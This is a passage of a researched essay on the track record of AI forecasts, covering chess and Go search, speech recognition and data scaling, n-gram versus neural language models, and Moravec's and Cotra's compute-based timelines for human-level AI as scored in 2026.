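For forecasting, the scatter around the line is more useful than the percentage explained. A typical chess program lies about 180 points from the line and a typical Go program about 400. Compute grew 38% a year in chess and 95% in Go, so both distances correspond to a little over five years of progress. A forecaster who knew the slope and the future growth of compute exactly could still easily have been off by that much.

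Chess has since followed Go towards learned evaluation, without giving up fast search. AlphaZero won its 2018 matches against Stockfish, then the leading conventional program, while examining about 60,000 positions per second to Stockfish's 60 million. Stockfish's developers responded in 2020 by adding a small neural network to their alpha-beta search. Each move changes only a few pieces, so the program can update most of the network's calculation rather than redo it, and it still examines millions of positions per second. By July 2021 Stockfish was rated 3547, which is 665 points above the highest human rating, though computers and people earn their ratings against different opponents.

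Stockfish's developers later removed its hand-written evaluation altogether. Leela Chess Zero, its main rival, follows AlphaZero more closely, using a larger network and searching far fewer positions than Stockfish. Both programs now learn from data how to evaluate positions, but people still write the rules for which lines Stockfish cuts short and which it searches more deeply.

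## Speech recognition and web text: forecasts from more data

The chess forecasts extrapolated the gains from faster search. In speech recognition and text processing, researchers measured how performance improved with more training data, and some asked how much data would be enough. Roughly as much data as they had in mind later became available, but other systems made better use of it than the ones they had measured.

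### From rules to statistics in speech

*On Integrating Insights from Human Speech Perception into Automatic Speech Recognition* (Dusan and Rabiner, 2005) reports that the earliest speech recognizers compared short stretches of sound with stored templates of *phonemes* (basic speech sounds like the "b" in "bat"), syllables or words. In the 1970s the US defense research agency sponsored a speech recognition competition. According to Sutton, many entrants built hand-written knowledge of words, phonemes and the vocal tract into their systems, while their rivals used statistical methods.

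The recognizer used a *hidden Markov model*, which treats speech as a chain of hidden states, roughly the successive parts of phonemes. Training on recordings estimated how likely each state was to produce a given sound and to lead to the next state. A separate *language model* estimated how likely each word was to follow the words before it. The recognizer then searched for the word sequence that best fit both models. These systems still had a lot of built-in knowledge, including a dictionary that spelled each word in phonemes, but they learned the probabilities from data.

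The statistical side won. Frederick Jelinek, who led much of this work at IBM, told a workshop in 1985 that "every time we fire a phonetician/linguist, the performance of our system goes up". Moore (2005) records the remark in *Results from a Survey of Attendees at ASRU 1997 and 2003*. By 2001 researchers took it for granted that systems trained on large collections of speech beat those with more phonetic knowledge. Sutton cites this contest as evidence for his view, but he wrote long after it was over. The next forecaster doubted that the statistical method could keep its lead.

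### Moore's extrapolation

In *There's No Data Like More Data* (2001), Roger Moore, then at the British company 20/20 Speech, asked how much speech a recognizer would need to match a human listener. He measured performance by *word error rate*, the number of words a system inserts, omits or gets wrong divided by the number of words spoken.

Published data were scarce. Moore relied on Lamel and colleagues, who had trained a recognizer for broadcast news on transcripts that another recognizer had produced. In one version they used these transcripts as they were, and in the other they filtered them with the help of closed captions:

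| Hours, filtered | Word error rate | Hours, unfiltered | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 25.7% | 8 | 26.4% |
| 13 | 23.7% | 17 | 25.2% |
| 21 | 22.5% | 28 | 24.3% |
| 57 | 21.1% | 76 | 22.4% |
| 108 | 19.9% | 140 | 21.0% |

When Moore plotted error against the logarithm of the hours, both sets of points fell close to straight, parallel lines. A least-squares fit to the table gives

unfiltered: error = 30.46 − 4.34 · log10(hours)

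filtered: error = 28.84 − 4.47 · log10(hours)

Each tenfold increase in data therefore removes about 4.4 percentage points of error. Moore estimated that a ten-year-old has heard about 10,000 hours of speech. With that much data, the two lines give error rates of 13% and 11%, and he read off 12%. The lines reach zero error at about 10 million and 3 million hours. He compared the larger figure to what a person would hear in 100 lifetimes.

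In *A Comparison of the Data Requirements of Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* (2003), Moore used newer results from the same group and this time estimated that error would approach zero at 600,000 to 800,000 hours. The new results fit a straight line less well than the old ones. With human transcripts, error fell from 53.1% at 0.2 hours to 33.3% at one hour, then to 20.7% at 33 hours, 19.1% at 67 and 18.0% at 123. A line through all five points reaches zero at 2,700 hours, but a line through the last three, where the curve is flatter, reaches it at about 750,000, which is within Moore's range.

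The choice of curve matters just as much. A power law, the kind of formula used for the crossover calculation, fits the filtered data from 2001 at least as well as the straight line does:

error = 29.7 · hours^(−0.086)

At 3 million hours, where the straight line reaches zero, this curve still gives an error of about 8%. It reaches 5% only at about a billion hours. The five points span an 18-fold range of data, so nobody could have known from them which curve would hold as the data grew by another factor of 10,000 or more.

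Zero error is also a stricter target than human performance. Moore cited a 1997 comparison in which machines made about ten times as many errors as people. If human error on this task were about 2%, the filtered line would reach that level at about a million hours.

Moore concluded that relying on ever more data was not a satisfactory route to human-level recognition, and that the field needed "a change in approach" that would alter the slope of the line. In 2001 he said this meant "more structured models", and warned that researchers might be squandering the data they had. In 2003 he asked more generally for methods that get more out of existing data.

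### What speech researchers expected

Many of Moore's colleagues agreed with him. Dusan and Rabiner wrote that in 2005 "more conservative researchers" thought much more training data would be enough, while many others thought that matching people would take new discoveries. Dusan and Rabiner sided with the second group and called for "radical modifications", preferably inspired by human hearing. They argued that the brain probably recognizes words, syllables and the transitions between sounds in parallel, while recognizers built words from phonemes alone. They also listed artificial neural networks and hidden Markov models among the techniques that had matured and begun to level off.

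Scharenborg (2007), in *Reaching over the gap*, expected that more training data would not bring recognizers close to human performance. She too hoped that research on human listeners would supply the missing structure. She accepted that a new approach might perform worse at first, as methods do before their crossover point.

Moore surveyed researchers from the wider field at the 1997 and 2003 meetings of ASRU, a leading speech recognition workshop, asking them to name the year in which various statements would become true, or to answer "never". Slightly under half of the attendees replied. After the first survey, the participants decided not to publish the results because doing so might put off funding agencies.

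| Statement | Mean year, 1997 | Mean year, 2003 | "Never", 2003 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy equals that of the average human transcriber | 2046 | 2039 | 19% |
| Public proceedings are transcribed automatically | 2041 | 2025 | 4% |
| Most recognizers have abandoned hidden Markov models | not asked | 2029 | 41% |
| Most recognizers have abandoned word-count language models | not asked | 2022 | 47% |

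The means are misleading because a few respondents gave extreme dates. In 2003, one person expected human-level accuracy in the year 3827. If all of the roughly 84 people who returned a form gave a date for that statement, this one reply raised the mean by about 21 years, from about 2018. In 1997, a reply of 3001 raised the mean by about 13 years.

In both the 1997 and 2003 surveys, the average answer to a statement was most often about ten years after the survey. One respondent in 1997 answered "in 10 years" to every statement, and added that this answer had been valid 25 years earlier and would stay valid for another 25.

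### What 680,000 hours achieved

Neural networks began to displace the older models within a few years of Scharenborg's review, and the amount of data was a major reason. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision*, report that early deep networks were only competitive with hidden Markov systems on a collection with three hours of training speech, but by 2011 they made 30% fewer word errors on a much larger one. At first the networks only supplied the sound probabilities inside a hidden Markov model, but later they replaced the whole system.

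Radford and colleagues at OpenAI introduced Whisper, a system trained on 680,000 hours of transcribed audio from the internet. About 438,000 of those hours paired English speech with English text. The researchers chose a standard transformer so that improvements in the model's design would not obscure the effect of the data. Whisper has no phoneme dictionary and learns to write the transcript directly.

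"Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision" compares Whisper with professional transcribers on 25 recordings. Four services that used only people did better than Whisper by a fraction of a percentage point, and a service that combined people with software did better by 1.15 percentage points. Whisper was therefore close to human level in English about four years after the adjusted survey mean of 2018.

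Radford and colleagues also trained a medium-sized version on smaller parts of the data:

| Hours of training data | Word error rate, English | Word error rate, many languages |
|---|---|---|
| 3,405 | 30.5% | 92.4% |
| 6,811 | 19.6% | 72.7% |
| 13,621 | 14.4% | 56.6% |
| 27,243 | 12.3% | 45.0% |
| 54,486 | 10.9% | 36.4% |
| 681,070 | 9.9% | 29.2% |

These English tests are harder and more varied than broadcast news, so their error rates are not comparable with Moore's, but the shape of the curve is still informative. On Moore's lines, the last step, a 12.5-fold increase in data, should have removed almost five points of error, but it removed one. Radford and colleagues suggest that English recognition may have been approaching the human limit, or that the model may have been too small and too briefly trained to use all the data.

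The benefit of more data is clearer in the other languages. Radford and colleagues compared languages with different amounts of training speech and found that error halved with every 16-fold increase, an exponent of 0.25. In Moore's data the exponent was 0.086, so halving the error would take about 3,200 times as much speech. The comparison is rough, because one figure comes from differences between languages and the other from a single system, but it suggests that the slope did change, as Moore had said it must.

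Whisper was trained on 680,000 hours of audio, which falls within Moore's 2003 range of 600,000 to 800,000 hours mostly by luck. His earlier range was 3 to 10 million hours, and the later one depended on which data points he extrapolated from. Whisper doesn't test his trend lines, because they described hidden Markov models transcribing broadcast news.

Moore still deserves credit for seeing that the existing method improved too slowly with more data and that progress would require another method. But he did not name the successor or say when it would arrive, and his 2001 hint pointed toward more built-in structure, when the successor had less. He was also too pessimistic about the supply of data. The 140 hours in his first table and Whisper's 680,000 are 22 years apart, so the amount doubled about every 1.8 years. In 2001 that growth would have seemed absurd to anyone thinking of paid transcribers,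 but most of it came from transcripts that were already on the web.

The number of hours of training audio also doesn't measure what the audio contains. Whisper's developers did a good deal of curating. They wrote rules to detect transcripts that other recognizers had produced, for example by their lack of commas, and manually inspected the sources with the highest error rates. *Automatic Speech Recognition in the Modern Era*, a 2025 survey, nevertheless concludes from Whisper that scale and diversity can substitute for careful curation. *OLMoASR* (2025), an open project that assembled data on Whisper's scale, argues that the composition of the data is central. An earlier open imitation of Whisper, trained on a mix of academic datasets, fell short of the original even after improvements to the model and the training recipe.

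The choice of test can produce an equally large error in a forecast. In 2015, "Deep Speech 2" reported that a neural recognizer trained on 12,000 hours of speech had an error rate of 5.3% on clean recordings of people reading aloud, against 5.8% for humans. The paper said that a general-purpose system probably had little room left to improve on such speech. Within seven years, the best error rate on that test was 1.4%. Yet systems trained on recordings from the same collection still made about twice as many errors as a person on other kinds of speech. Radford and colleagues compared Whisper with one such system that had the same 2.7% error rate on the clean recordings, and Whisper made 55% fewer errors on average on the other test sets.

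Newer systems are more accurate than Whisper and have partly moved away from its plain design. *Open ASR Leaderboard* (Srivastav, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) ranked 86 systems as of March 2026. The best had an average English error of 5.42%, compared with 7.44% for Whisper large v3. The most accurate open systems process the sound with a Conformer, a transformer with added convolution layers, which bring back some built-in structure. Six of the top ten systems write the transcript with a language model pretrained on large amounts of text.

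None of the open models in the ranking uses a hidden Markov model as its main architecture. The 41% who answered "never" in 2003 were wrong, at least about published systems, and the change came before the mean predicted date of 2029.

The ranking is also evidence against choosing a method by how much data it can use. *Self-supervised* systems learn from audio without transcripts, which is far more plentiful than transcribed audio, and by 2021 they had used a million hours of it. They support more than 1,600 languages, but the best of them ranks only 53rd on short English recordings.

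### A billion words of text

Text was easier to collect than transcribed speech, so researchers could test the effect of a thousandfold increase in data much earlier. Michele Banko and Eric Brill of Microsoft wanted a better grammar checker, and before designing a new algorithm, they tried giving existing ones more text. *Scaling to Very Very Large Corpora for Natural Language Disambiguation* (2001) reports the results.

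Banko and Brill's task was to choose between words that people confuse, such as "then" and "than" or "principal" and "principle". Well-edited text already contains the right answer, so nobody has to label training examples by hand. Earlier work had used at most a million words. Banko and Brill collected a billion and trained several learning methods on growing portions of them. Accuracy kept rising roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of words, up to the full billion.

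The ranking of the methods changed as the training data grew. In a companion paper, *Mitigating the Paucity-of-Data Problem*, Banko and Brill describe a very simple learner that memorizes the words on either side of the gap. If it has seen the same two neighbors before, it chooses the word that appeared between them most often. Otherwise it looks at the preceding word alone, then at the following word alone, and finally picks the most common option. This learner was among the best at a million words but the worst at a billion.

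A forecaster who ranked the methods at a million words would therefore have chosen one that later came last. But the choice of method mattered less than the amount of data. The worst method trained on about 20 million words beat the best trained on one million. Combining several methods by vote, a standard way to raise accuracy, helped with small training sets but reduced accuracy with the largest.

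These gains had not been visible in the old data. Banko and Brill plotted a curve for an established method up to a million words on an ordinary scale, and it seemed to be leveling off. Any logarithmic curve looks like that on an ordinary scale. Going from 900,000 to a million words is less than a twentieth of a tenfold increase on a logarithmic scale, so the end of the curve is nearly flat even if the next tenfold increase will bring as large a gain as the last one.

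They recommended that the field put more effort into building larger training collections and less into comparing methods on small ones. As a forecast, this was right about the value of data but less so about its source. Much of their plan concerned text that people labeled with grammatical information. They calculated that labeling a billion words by hand would cost $15 million, and that better tools might reduce this to $200,000. Language models later learned from ordinary text without such labels.

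Banko and Brill tried to avoid the labeling, with mixed results. They trained a committee of classifiers on a million correctly labeled words, let it label more text, and kept only the examples on which every member agreed. Accuracy at choosing between "then" and "than" rose from 96.2% to 97.2% with 100 million words, but fell to 95.9% with 500 million because the biased selection of examples outweighed the benefit of having more of them. A billion correctly labeled words gave 98.8%.

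Banko and Brill also examined the errors that one method still made after training on a billion words. They attributed 57% to informative words missing from the training text, a problem that more text could fix. Another 42% came from contexts that the method's features could not resolve, as with "you're" in "It's like you're king of the hill". They wrote that simply adding data would not fix these errors.

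### Two trillion words and a crude shortcut

Word-count language models were the most extreme test of adding data. An *n-gram* is a sequence of n consecutive words. To estimate how likely "wheelbarrow" is after "the red", a 3-gram model divides the number of times "the red wheelbarrow" appears in the training text by the number of times "the red" appears. Training is little more than counting, and many computers can share the work.

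Most possible sequences never occur in the training text, so their estimated probability is zero. *Smoothing* corrects this. The best standard method, Kneser-Ney smoothing, takes a little probability away from the sequences that occur in the text and spreads it over the others, giving more to words that appear in many different contexts. Because the corrections must keep all the probabilities consistent, they take a lot of computation for a very large model.

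In *Large Language Models in Machine Translation*, Brants, Popat and colleagues (2007) built such models at Google from up to two trillion *tokens* (words and punctuation marks), with up to 300 billion n-grams. To limit the computation, they invented a method called Stupid Backoff. If a sequence has never occurred, the program drops the earliest word and looks up the shorter sequence. In a lecture, Heafield gives the example of "in the Ugrasena", which has a count of zero, so the program uses the frequency of "Ugrasena" after "the", about two in a billion. The patent application for the method (Brants and colleagues, 2008) adds a penalty, which can be a constant, each time the program shortens a sequence. The results don't add up to one, so they are scores and not true probabilities.

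As the training text grew, Stupid Backoff approached the quality of Kneser-Ney smoothing, because smoothing matters only where counts are missing or unreliable, and more text leaves fewer such gaps. Nothing in the method would make it overtake Kneser-Ney at equal data. It won because in 2007 Google thought Kneser-Ney, the better method, required too much computation at that scale.

Growing compute then removed the cruder method's advantage by making the more careful method, Kneser-Ney smoothing, practical at large scale. According to *Estimating Large Language Models with KenLM*, a single machine built a Kneser-Ney model with 500 billion distinct n-grams. The training text had 975 billion tokens after duplicate sentences were removed and more than 1,800 billion before, roughly the scale that Google had worked at seven years earlier. A forecaster who expected growing compute to favor the cruder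 method would have been wrong.

### Why word counts lost

In 2007, a forecaster looking for the method that could use the most text would have chosen n-gram models, which count short sequences of words. They ran easily on two trillion tokens and kept improving. *Language Modeling in the Era of Abundant Data* (Chelba, 2017) shows perplexity falling from 190 to 108 as Google's models grew from 15 million n-grams to 12.7 billion. N-gram models were an ideal candidate under a loose reading of Sutton's criterion, that a good method continues to benefit from more compute.

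A word-count model based on five-word sequences predicts each word from only the four before it, so even unlimited text would not let it use a clue from the previous sentence. Using longer sequences would require vastly more text. With a vocabulary of 100,000 words, there are 10^25 possible five-word sequences, and each additional word multiplies that number by 100,000. Two trillion tokens can contain at most two trillion five-word sequences. Most of the possible sequences are nonsense, but many sensible ones are missing too.

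The model also counts each sequence separately, so its counts of "the cat slept" don't improve its estimate of how likely "the dog slept" is. A neural network represents words as lists of numbers, and words used in similar ways end up with similar numbers. What it learns from one sentence therefore carries over to similar sentences, so it learns more from the same text.

On a standard test with about a billion words of training text, Chelba reports a perplexity of 67.6 for a Kneser-Ney model and 51.3 for a recurrent neural network, which reads text one word at a time. A more elaborate model built on word patterns with gaps in them came close to the network, at 52.9, and a combination of all the models did better than any single model, at 41.0. At that point the evidence favored neural networks but didn't rule out a hybrid.

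Machine translation provides a measured crossover. The older *phrase-based* systems assembled translations from stored pairs of phrases and used a word-count language model to choose the most fluent result. Khayrallah and Koehn (2018), in *On the Impact of Various Types of Noise on Neural Machine Translation*, present a comparison of English–Spanish systems trained on 0.4 million to 386 million words of translated text. The scores are in BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation (higher is better):

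| Words of translated text | Phrase-based | Phrase-based with a big language model | Neural |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 million | 16.4 | 21.8 | 1.6 |
| 3 million | 21.2 | 26.2 | 14.7 |
| 12 million | 23.5 | 27.9 | 22.4 |
| 24 million | 24.7 | 28.6 | 25.7 |
| 96 million | 26.9 | 29.6 | 29.2 |
| 193 million | 27.8 | 30.1 | 30.3 |
| 386 million | 28.6 | 30.4 | 31.1 |

With little data, the neural system was practically useless. It passed the plain phrase-based system at about 15 million words. Adding a big language model to the phrase-based system, as Google had done, delayed the crossover to roughly 150 million words. The benefit of the big language model shrank from 5.4 points with the smallest training set to 1.8 with the largest.

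At 3 million words, the neural system was still far behind both phrase-based systems. But over the previous three doublings of the data, it had narrowed the gap by about 2.8 points per doubling with the plain system and 2.9 with the one that had the big language model. A forecaster who extended those rates would have correctly predicted that the neural system would overtake both. They would have put the first crossover at about 15 million words, which is almost exactly right, and the second at about 50 million, a third of the true figure. The second estimate was too low because the neural system's advantage in points gained per doubling shrank as all the scores rose.

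## Dating human-level AI from hardware trends

Forecasters could extrapolate scores in chess and speech recognition, but general intelligence has no such score. Those who wanted to predict when human-level AI would arrive instead estimated how much compute a brain uses, or how much it would take to train a machine equivalent to one. They then estimated how fast affordable compute was growing and calculated when it would reach that amount.

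This method works like the chess forecast, but its target is the computing power of a brain instead of the champion's rating. Chess programmers had measured how much stronger a faster program played, whereas the brain forecast depends on the assumption that once the hardware is powerful enough, somebody will soon work out how to make it intelligent.

### Moravec's estimates

The roboticist Hans Moravec worked on this calculation for three decades. Moravec (1976), in *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE*, assumed that the brain has 40 billion neurons, each able to switch on or off once per millisecond. He put its processing power at about a million times that of a PDP-10, the usual computer at AI laboratories. Electronics had been getting ten times cheaper every five years, and he expected prices to fall a hundredfold in the next five years as microprocessors reached mass markets, then tenfold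 in the five years after that. A million dollars then bought about a thousand small machines of nearly PDP-10 power. By 1986, he expected, it would buy the equivalent of a million such machines, enough to match a brain.

Moravec used the history of flight to argue that hardware comes first. Inventors with weak engines needed almost perfect aerodynamics, but "with enough power anything will fly", and a clumsy aircraft that flies can be improved. He thought AI researchers were wasting effort on shortcuts that might not exist.

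*Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976) is an early reply in the files of John McCarthy, Moravec's adviser. It says there is no guarantee that existing ideas would produce human-level intelligence, even with a billion times the processing power. It suggests that existing computers might be enough if somebody programmed them well, but concedes that the shortest path might still include Moravec's millionfold increase.

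Moravec later replaced the count of switching neurons with a comparison based on the retina, the part of the brain whose function he could best match to a computer program. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, sets out the steps:

1. The retina detects edges and motion at about a million points, ten times per second.
2. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes a billion instructions per second.
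3. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching the brain takes 100 trillion.

In the 1988 book *Mind Children* he had scaled up by the number of neurons instead of by volume, and got 10 trillion. These are the three main versions:

| Version | Operations per second to match a brain | When the hardware would be affordable |
|---|---|---|
| 1976 essay | about 1 trillion | 1986, for $1 million |
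| *Mind Children*, 1988 | 10 trillion | before 2010 for $10 million, by 2030 for $1,000 |
| 1998 paper | 100 trillion | in the 2020s, for about $1,000 |

The estimate of the brain's computing power rose a hundredfold over 22 years, but faster growth in computing offset much of the increase. Anders Sandberg, one of the commenters on the 1998 paper, counted signals between groups of neurons and got a figure another hundred times higher. If computers double in speed every year, as Moravec thought they were doing by then, that delays the predicted date by less than seven years. The method is attractive mainly because large errors in the brain estimate change the date relatively little.

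The price in the last column mattered more. In 1998 the largest supercomputers were already within a factor of a hundred of Moravec's target, and he expected their successors to pass it within a decade. But he didn't believe anyone would use a machine costing tens of millions of dollars to imitate one person, so he based his forecast on when a $1,000 machine would reach the target. When a commenter asked why nobody should spend the money sooner, Moravec answered that he preferred "hacking patiently towards AI around 2020" to campaigning for a crash program.

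Moravec had argued that AI stagnated from 1960 to 1990 because its researchers were stuck with computers that ran about a million instructions per second. In *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (1998), the economist Robin Hanson questioned this link between hardware and progress. He pointed out that Moravec's examples of progress, such as chess and speech recognition, came from fields that many researchers had avoided because they seemed limited by computing power. Those researchers had chosen problems that they thought were limited by knowledge, where faster machines might not help. Hanson added that if compute really determined the rate of progress, funders should fire most researchers and buy supercomputers for the rest.

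Moravec worked through the suggestion in a toy model. In it, 1,000 researchers on ordinary workstations reached human-level AI in year 20, while ten researchers on supercomputers reached it in year 14, provided that ten people could make all the necessary discoveries. He doubted they could, because discoveries depend partly on luck and so require many attempts.

### Cotra's biological anchors

Moravec had estimated how much computation it would take to run a brain, and Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy, estimated how much it would take to train one. She presented the result in September 2020 in *Draft report on AI timelines*, which became known as Bio Anchors. Her target was *transformative AI*, which she defined in a 2021 AXRP interview, *Forecasting Transformative AI*, as AI that makes economic growth ten times faster.

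She used several biological quantities, or anchors, to estimate the compute required:

- **Lifetime:** the compute that a human brain uses while growing up.
- **Neural network:** the compute needed to train a network of roughly brain size, in versions with short, medium and long *horizons*. The horizon is how long the system must act before it learns whether it did well.
- **Genome:** the compute needed to train a network with about as many adjustable numbers as the genome has units of information.
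- **Evolution:** the compute performed by all animal brains over evolutionary history, which comes to more than 10^40 operations.

Most of the weight went to the neural network anchors. Their calculation has three factors:

training compute = operations per second × seconds per training example × number of examples

The best-known critic of Cotra's report attributes to it the round figures of 10^16 operations per second and 10^13 training examples. With those figures, training takes 10^29 operations if each example lasts a second, about 4 × 10^32 if each lasts an hour, and about 3 × 10^36 if each lasts a year. According to Epoch AI's guide to the report, Cotra gave the anchors a combined weight of 90% and reserved 10% for the possibility that all of them were far too low.

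She then projected that compute would keep getting cheaper. She expected spending on the largest training run to reach about $1 billion by 2025 and then double every two years, up to a ceiling of 1% of US economic output. She also expected better algorithms to halve the compute needed for a given result every two to three years. According to the 2022 review *Biological Anchors*, the combined forecast put the chance of transformative AI at 10% by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100.

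Cotra's estimate of algorithmic progress had the least support of all her inputs, and she said she had spent the least time on it. Her main source was a measurement by Hernandez and Brown, who found that the compute needed to match a 2012 image classifier had halved every 16 months. She assumed a slower rate for transformative AI because researchers could not yet aim at it directly, as they can with a fixed benchmark.

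### Yudkowsky's objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of advanced AI, attacks the whole method in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), an imagined dialogue with Moravec, Open Philanthropy and others. He argues that the date depends on how much compute is available, how much people know about building AI, and how much compute they need at each level of knowledge. Forecasters can graph the first, but they have no good graph of the second and know almost nothing about the third, so he considers a careful estimate of the first wasted work.

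The brain doesn't fill the gap, he says, because a machine will use compute differently. A brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would predict that human-level AI will arrive the year engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts. People see that this would be absurd because they know how differently brains and chips use energy. He thinks the comparison of compute is just as bad, and only looks better because people know less about how brains and machines use compute.

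Yudkowsky's strongest evidence is historical. When Moravec was writing in 1988, programmers wrote chess programs and ran them. He could not have known that AI would come to depend on a separate training phase that uses vastly more compute than running the finished system. Even in 2007, when learning from large data sets was well established, the leading entry for the Netflix Prize, a contest to predict film ratings, averaged 107 models of several kinds. Yudkowsky reads this as a sign that the field had no standard way to turn a lot more compute into better results. A forecaster who correctly favored learning from data still wouldn't have arrived at large neural networks.

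He also tested Cotra's rate of algorithmic progress against the past. If better algorithms halve the compute requirement only every two to three years, then 2006 methods should play professional-level Go with 8 to 16 times AlphaGo's compute. He found this unbelievable, and the history of Go supports his view. No 2006 program was close to that level, and extra speed on that scale would not have closed the gap.

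Yudkowsky thought Cotra's date was too late, since developers would look for cheaper routes than the one she had priced. But he also doubted that her route would work. He suspected that the GPT design, scaled up to brain size, would stop improving at about the level of GPT-4, which didn't exist yet. In his dialogue *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, his opponents objected that these two views conflict. If the route works, its cost is a soft upper limit, because somebody will take either that route or a cheaper one. If it doesn't work, he has no reason to call the date too late. Yudkowsky conceded "some justice" in this, but replied that the biological estimate gives very little information about timing and that his belief in an earlier date comes from his own model of the field.

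### Replies and revisions

In the comments under the essay, Carl Shulman defended compute as the best single input. Compute had grown by many orders of magnitude while the number of researchers had grown by only a few, and he thought compute had driven more of the progress. He also noted that new algorithms often work badly on old hardware, so some of what looks like new knowledge is adaptation to faster machines.

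Vanessa Kosoy, another commenter, asked whether any realistic amount of extra compute would let chess-style search match AlphaGo, or let the chatbots of the 1960s compete with GPT-3. Mark Xu answered that each algorithm improves with compute only within a certain range, and that new algorithms mostly extend that range. This is a reasonable defense of the trend line, but it requires researchers to keep finding new algorithms on time. It also makes the trend useless for choosing an algorithm, because different algorithms sustain the trend at different times.

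In chess, how much hardware and algorithms each contributed to progress depends on the level of performance used to compare them. Paul Christiano compared old and new programs and estimated that modern algorithms could have won the 1995 computer championship with about 50 times less compute, while modern hardware could have won it for well over 1,000 times less money. Hardware contributed more by that measure, but algorithms matter far more if the target is 2015 performance, because the old programs can hardly reach that level however fast the hardware.

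Christiano also thought that Yudkowsky had misread Moravec. In the dialogue, Moravec predicts human-level AI for about 2010, but the passage Christiano quotes from the 1988 book, *Mind Children*, covers only when the hardware would be available and at what price. The publisher's description of the book puts human equivalence "within forty years", or by about 2028. In his 1999 article "Rise of the Robots", Moravec said that machines would start to rival human intelligence by 2050, at least two decades after the hardware became cheap.

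Cotra (2022), in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, moved her dates earlier, giving a 15% chance of transformative AI by 2030, 35% by 2036 and 60% by 2050, with a median of about 2040. She had lowered the bar for what counts as transformative, had come to think that training with short horizons might be enough, and had seen faster progress than she expected. Of these, only the pace of progress is an outcome that the model could have been tested on.

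### The inputs scored in 2026

Moravec's hardware forecasts improved with each version. *Robot Predictions Evolution* (Moravec, 2004) reports that Virginia Tech had just built a machine from 1,100 Macintosh computers that ran more than 10 trillion operations per second and cost about $6 million. The supercomputer forecast in the 1988 book had therefore arrived at least five years before its deadline. At the same price per operation, $1 million bought more computing power than the 1976 target, so that forecast had also come true, up to 18 years late. The deadline for the 1998 paper's $1,000 machine is 2030, and some graphics cards for home computers already exceed 100 trillion operations per second, if low-precision arithmetic counts.

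None of these machines became intelligent when it reached the target speed, because training also takes a huge amount of computation. Training GPT-3 took about 10^23 operations, which would take a computer running at Moravec's 100 trillion operations per second about 32 years. Moravec also misjudged how much companies would spend. They spent far more than the tens of millions of dollars he thought too extravagant, instead of waiting until a computer as powerful as a brain cost $1,000, because they could sell copies of the trained system to millions of customers.

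The fullest scoring of Cotra's report is Scott Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (February 2026). It relies on a 2025 report card by John Crox, who compared Cotra's inputs, and those of Tom Davidson's 2023 successor model, with data from Epoch AI. Both forecasters were close on spending and the price of compute, but they left out the growing length of training runs. Their largest error was in algorithmic efficiency, which improved by about 200% a year instead of the roughly 30% they had assumed. Effective compute, which is compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, therefore grew by a factor of 10.7 a year instead of 3.6.

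A simplified calculation shows the effect. Alexander puts the distance from GPT-3 to Cotra's target at about twelve orders of magnitude, or a factor of a trillion. At constant growth from 2020, the dates are:

| Assumption | Growth per year | Years needed | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute and algorithms as forecast | 3.6× | 21.6 | 2042 |
| Algorithms at the 16-month halving, without Cotra's adjustment | 4.7× | 18.0 | 2038 |
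| Algorithms as measured, compute as forecast | 8.3× | 13.1 | 2033 |
| Both as measured | 10.7× | 11.7 | 2032 |

Cotra's own median was later than the first row because she expected growth to slow down. Algorithms account for about three quarters of the gap between 3.6 and 10.7 on a logarithmic scale. Her adjustment made the error worse, but the unadjusted measurement was also much too low. Alexander thinks this is because matching an old image classifier is an easy task with few savings left to find, while efficiency at the frontier improves much faster.

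The blogger Nostalgebraist had earlier complained that such a long report took its algorithmic forecast from one paper on image classifiers. Marius Hobbhahn had also guessed in 2022 that algorithms would improve faster than the report assumed, and said the model was overconfident because it treated such inputs as fixed values. Using a range for algorithmic progress would have put more probability on early dates.

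When Crox put the measured values into Davidson's model, it gave 2030 as the date for human-level AI. Alexander takes this as a sign that the framework was sound and that one wrong parameter threw off the forecast. That may be right, but 2030 is also a forecast, and the compute requirement is still largely untested. The lowest estimate of that requirement, the lifetime anchor, does look too low. Kosoy placed it only about ten times above the largest models of 2021, and training runs have since gone well past that without a tenfold speedup in economic growth.

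Events have partly supported Yudkowsky's objection. The largest error came from the growth of knowledge, which he had said nobody could graph, and it made the date too late, as he expected. But the developments he thought would make the calculation irrelevant haven't happened so far. Alexander finds that scaling laws have mostly held and that no new paradigm has replaced deep learning, though systems that spend more compute while answering have changed the trend in the length of tasks AI can do. Language models also improved well beyond GPT-4, but this doesn't strictly refute his guess about the GPT design, because developers changed the design and the training along the way. One change was *mixture of experts*, in which only part of the network works on each input. Yudkowsky had given it as an example of a modest improvement that could upset Cotra's numbers, though he doubted it would succeed.

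### What the forecasts said about methods

Moravec expected learning to matter more as computers grew. He had seen programs for reading printed text switch from hand-built detectors of letter shapes to training on examples. He predicted that large computers "at the factory" would process training sets and that manufacturers would copy the results into many cheaper machines, which is close to how companies now train and sell language models. But when Sandberg asked how much algorithms mattered, Moravec replied that designs more specialized than neural networks seemed "much superior for robots". He also expected intelligence to develop through mobile robots, which had to deal with the physical world. His hardware curve was not evidence for either opinion.

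Cotra's report was closer to the eventual method, since it put most of its weight on training large neural networks. But it treated better methods only as a reduction in the compute required. David Schneider-Joseph, quoted in *Open Thread 422*, found a similar gap in her estimate of how much less efficient machine learning was than the brain. She had based it partly on comparisons such as dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. He points out that these would have given nearly the same answer 20 years earlier or later, however much learning algorithms had changed.

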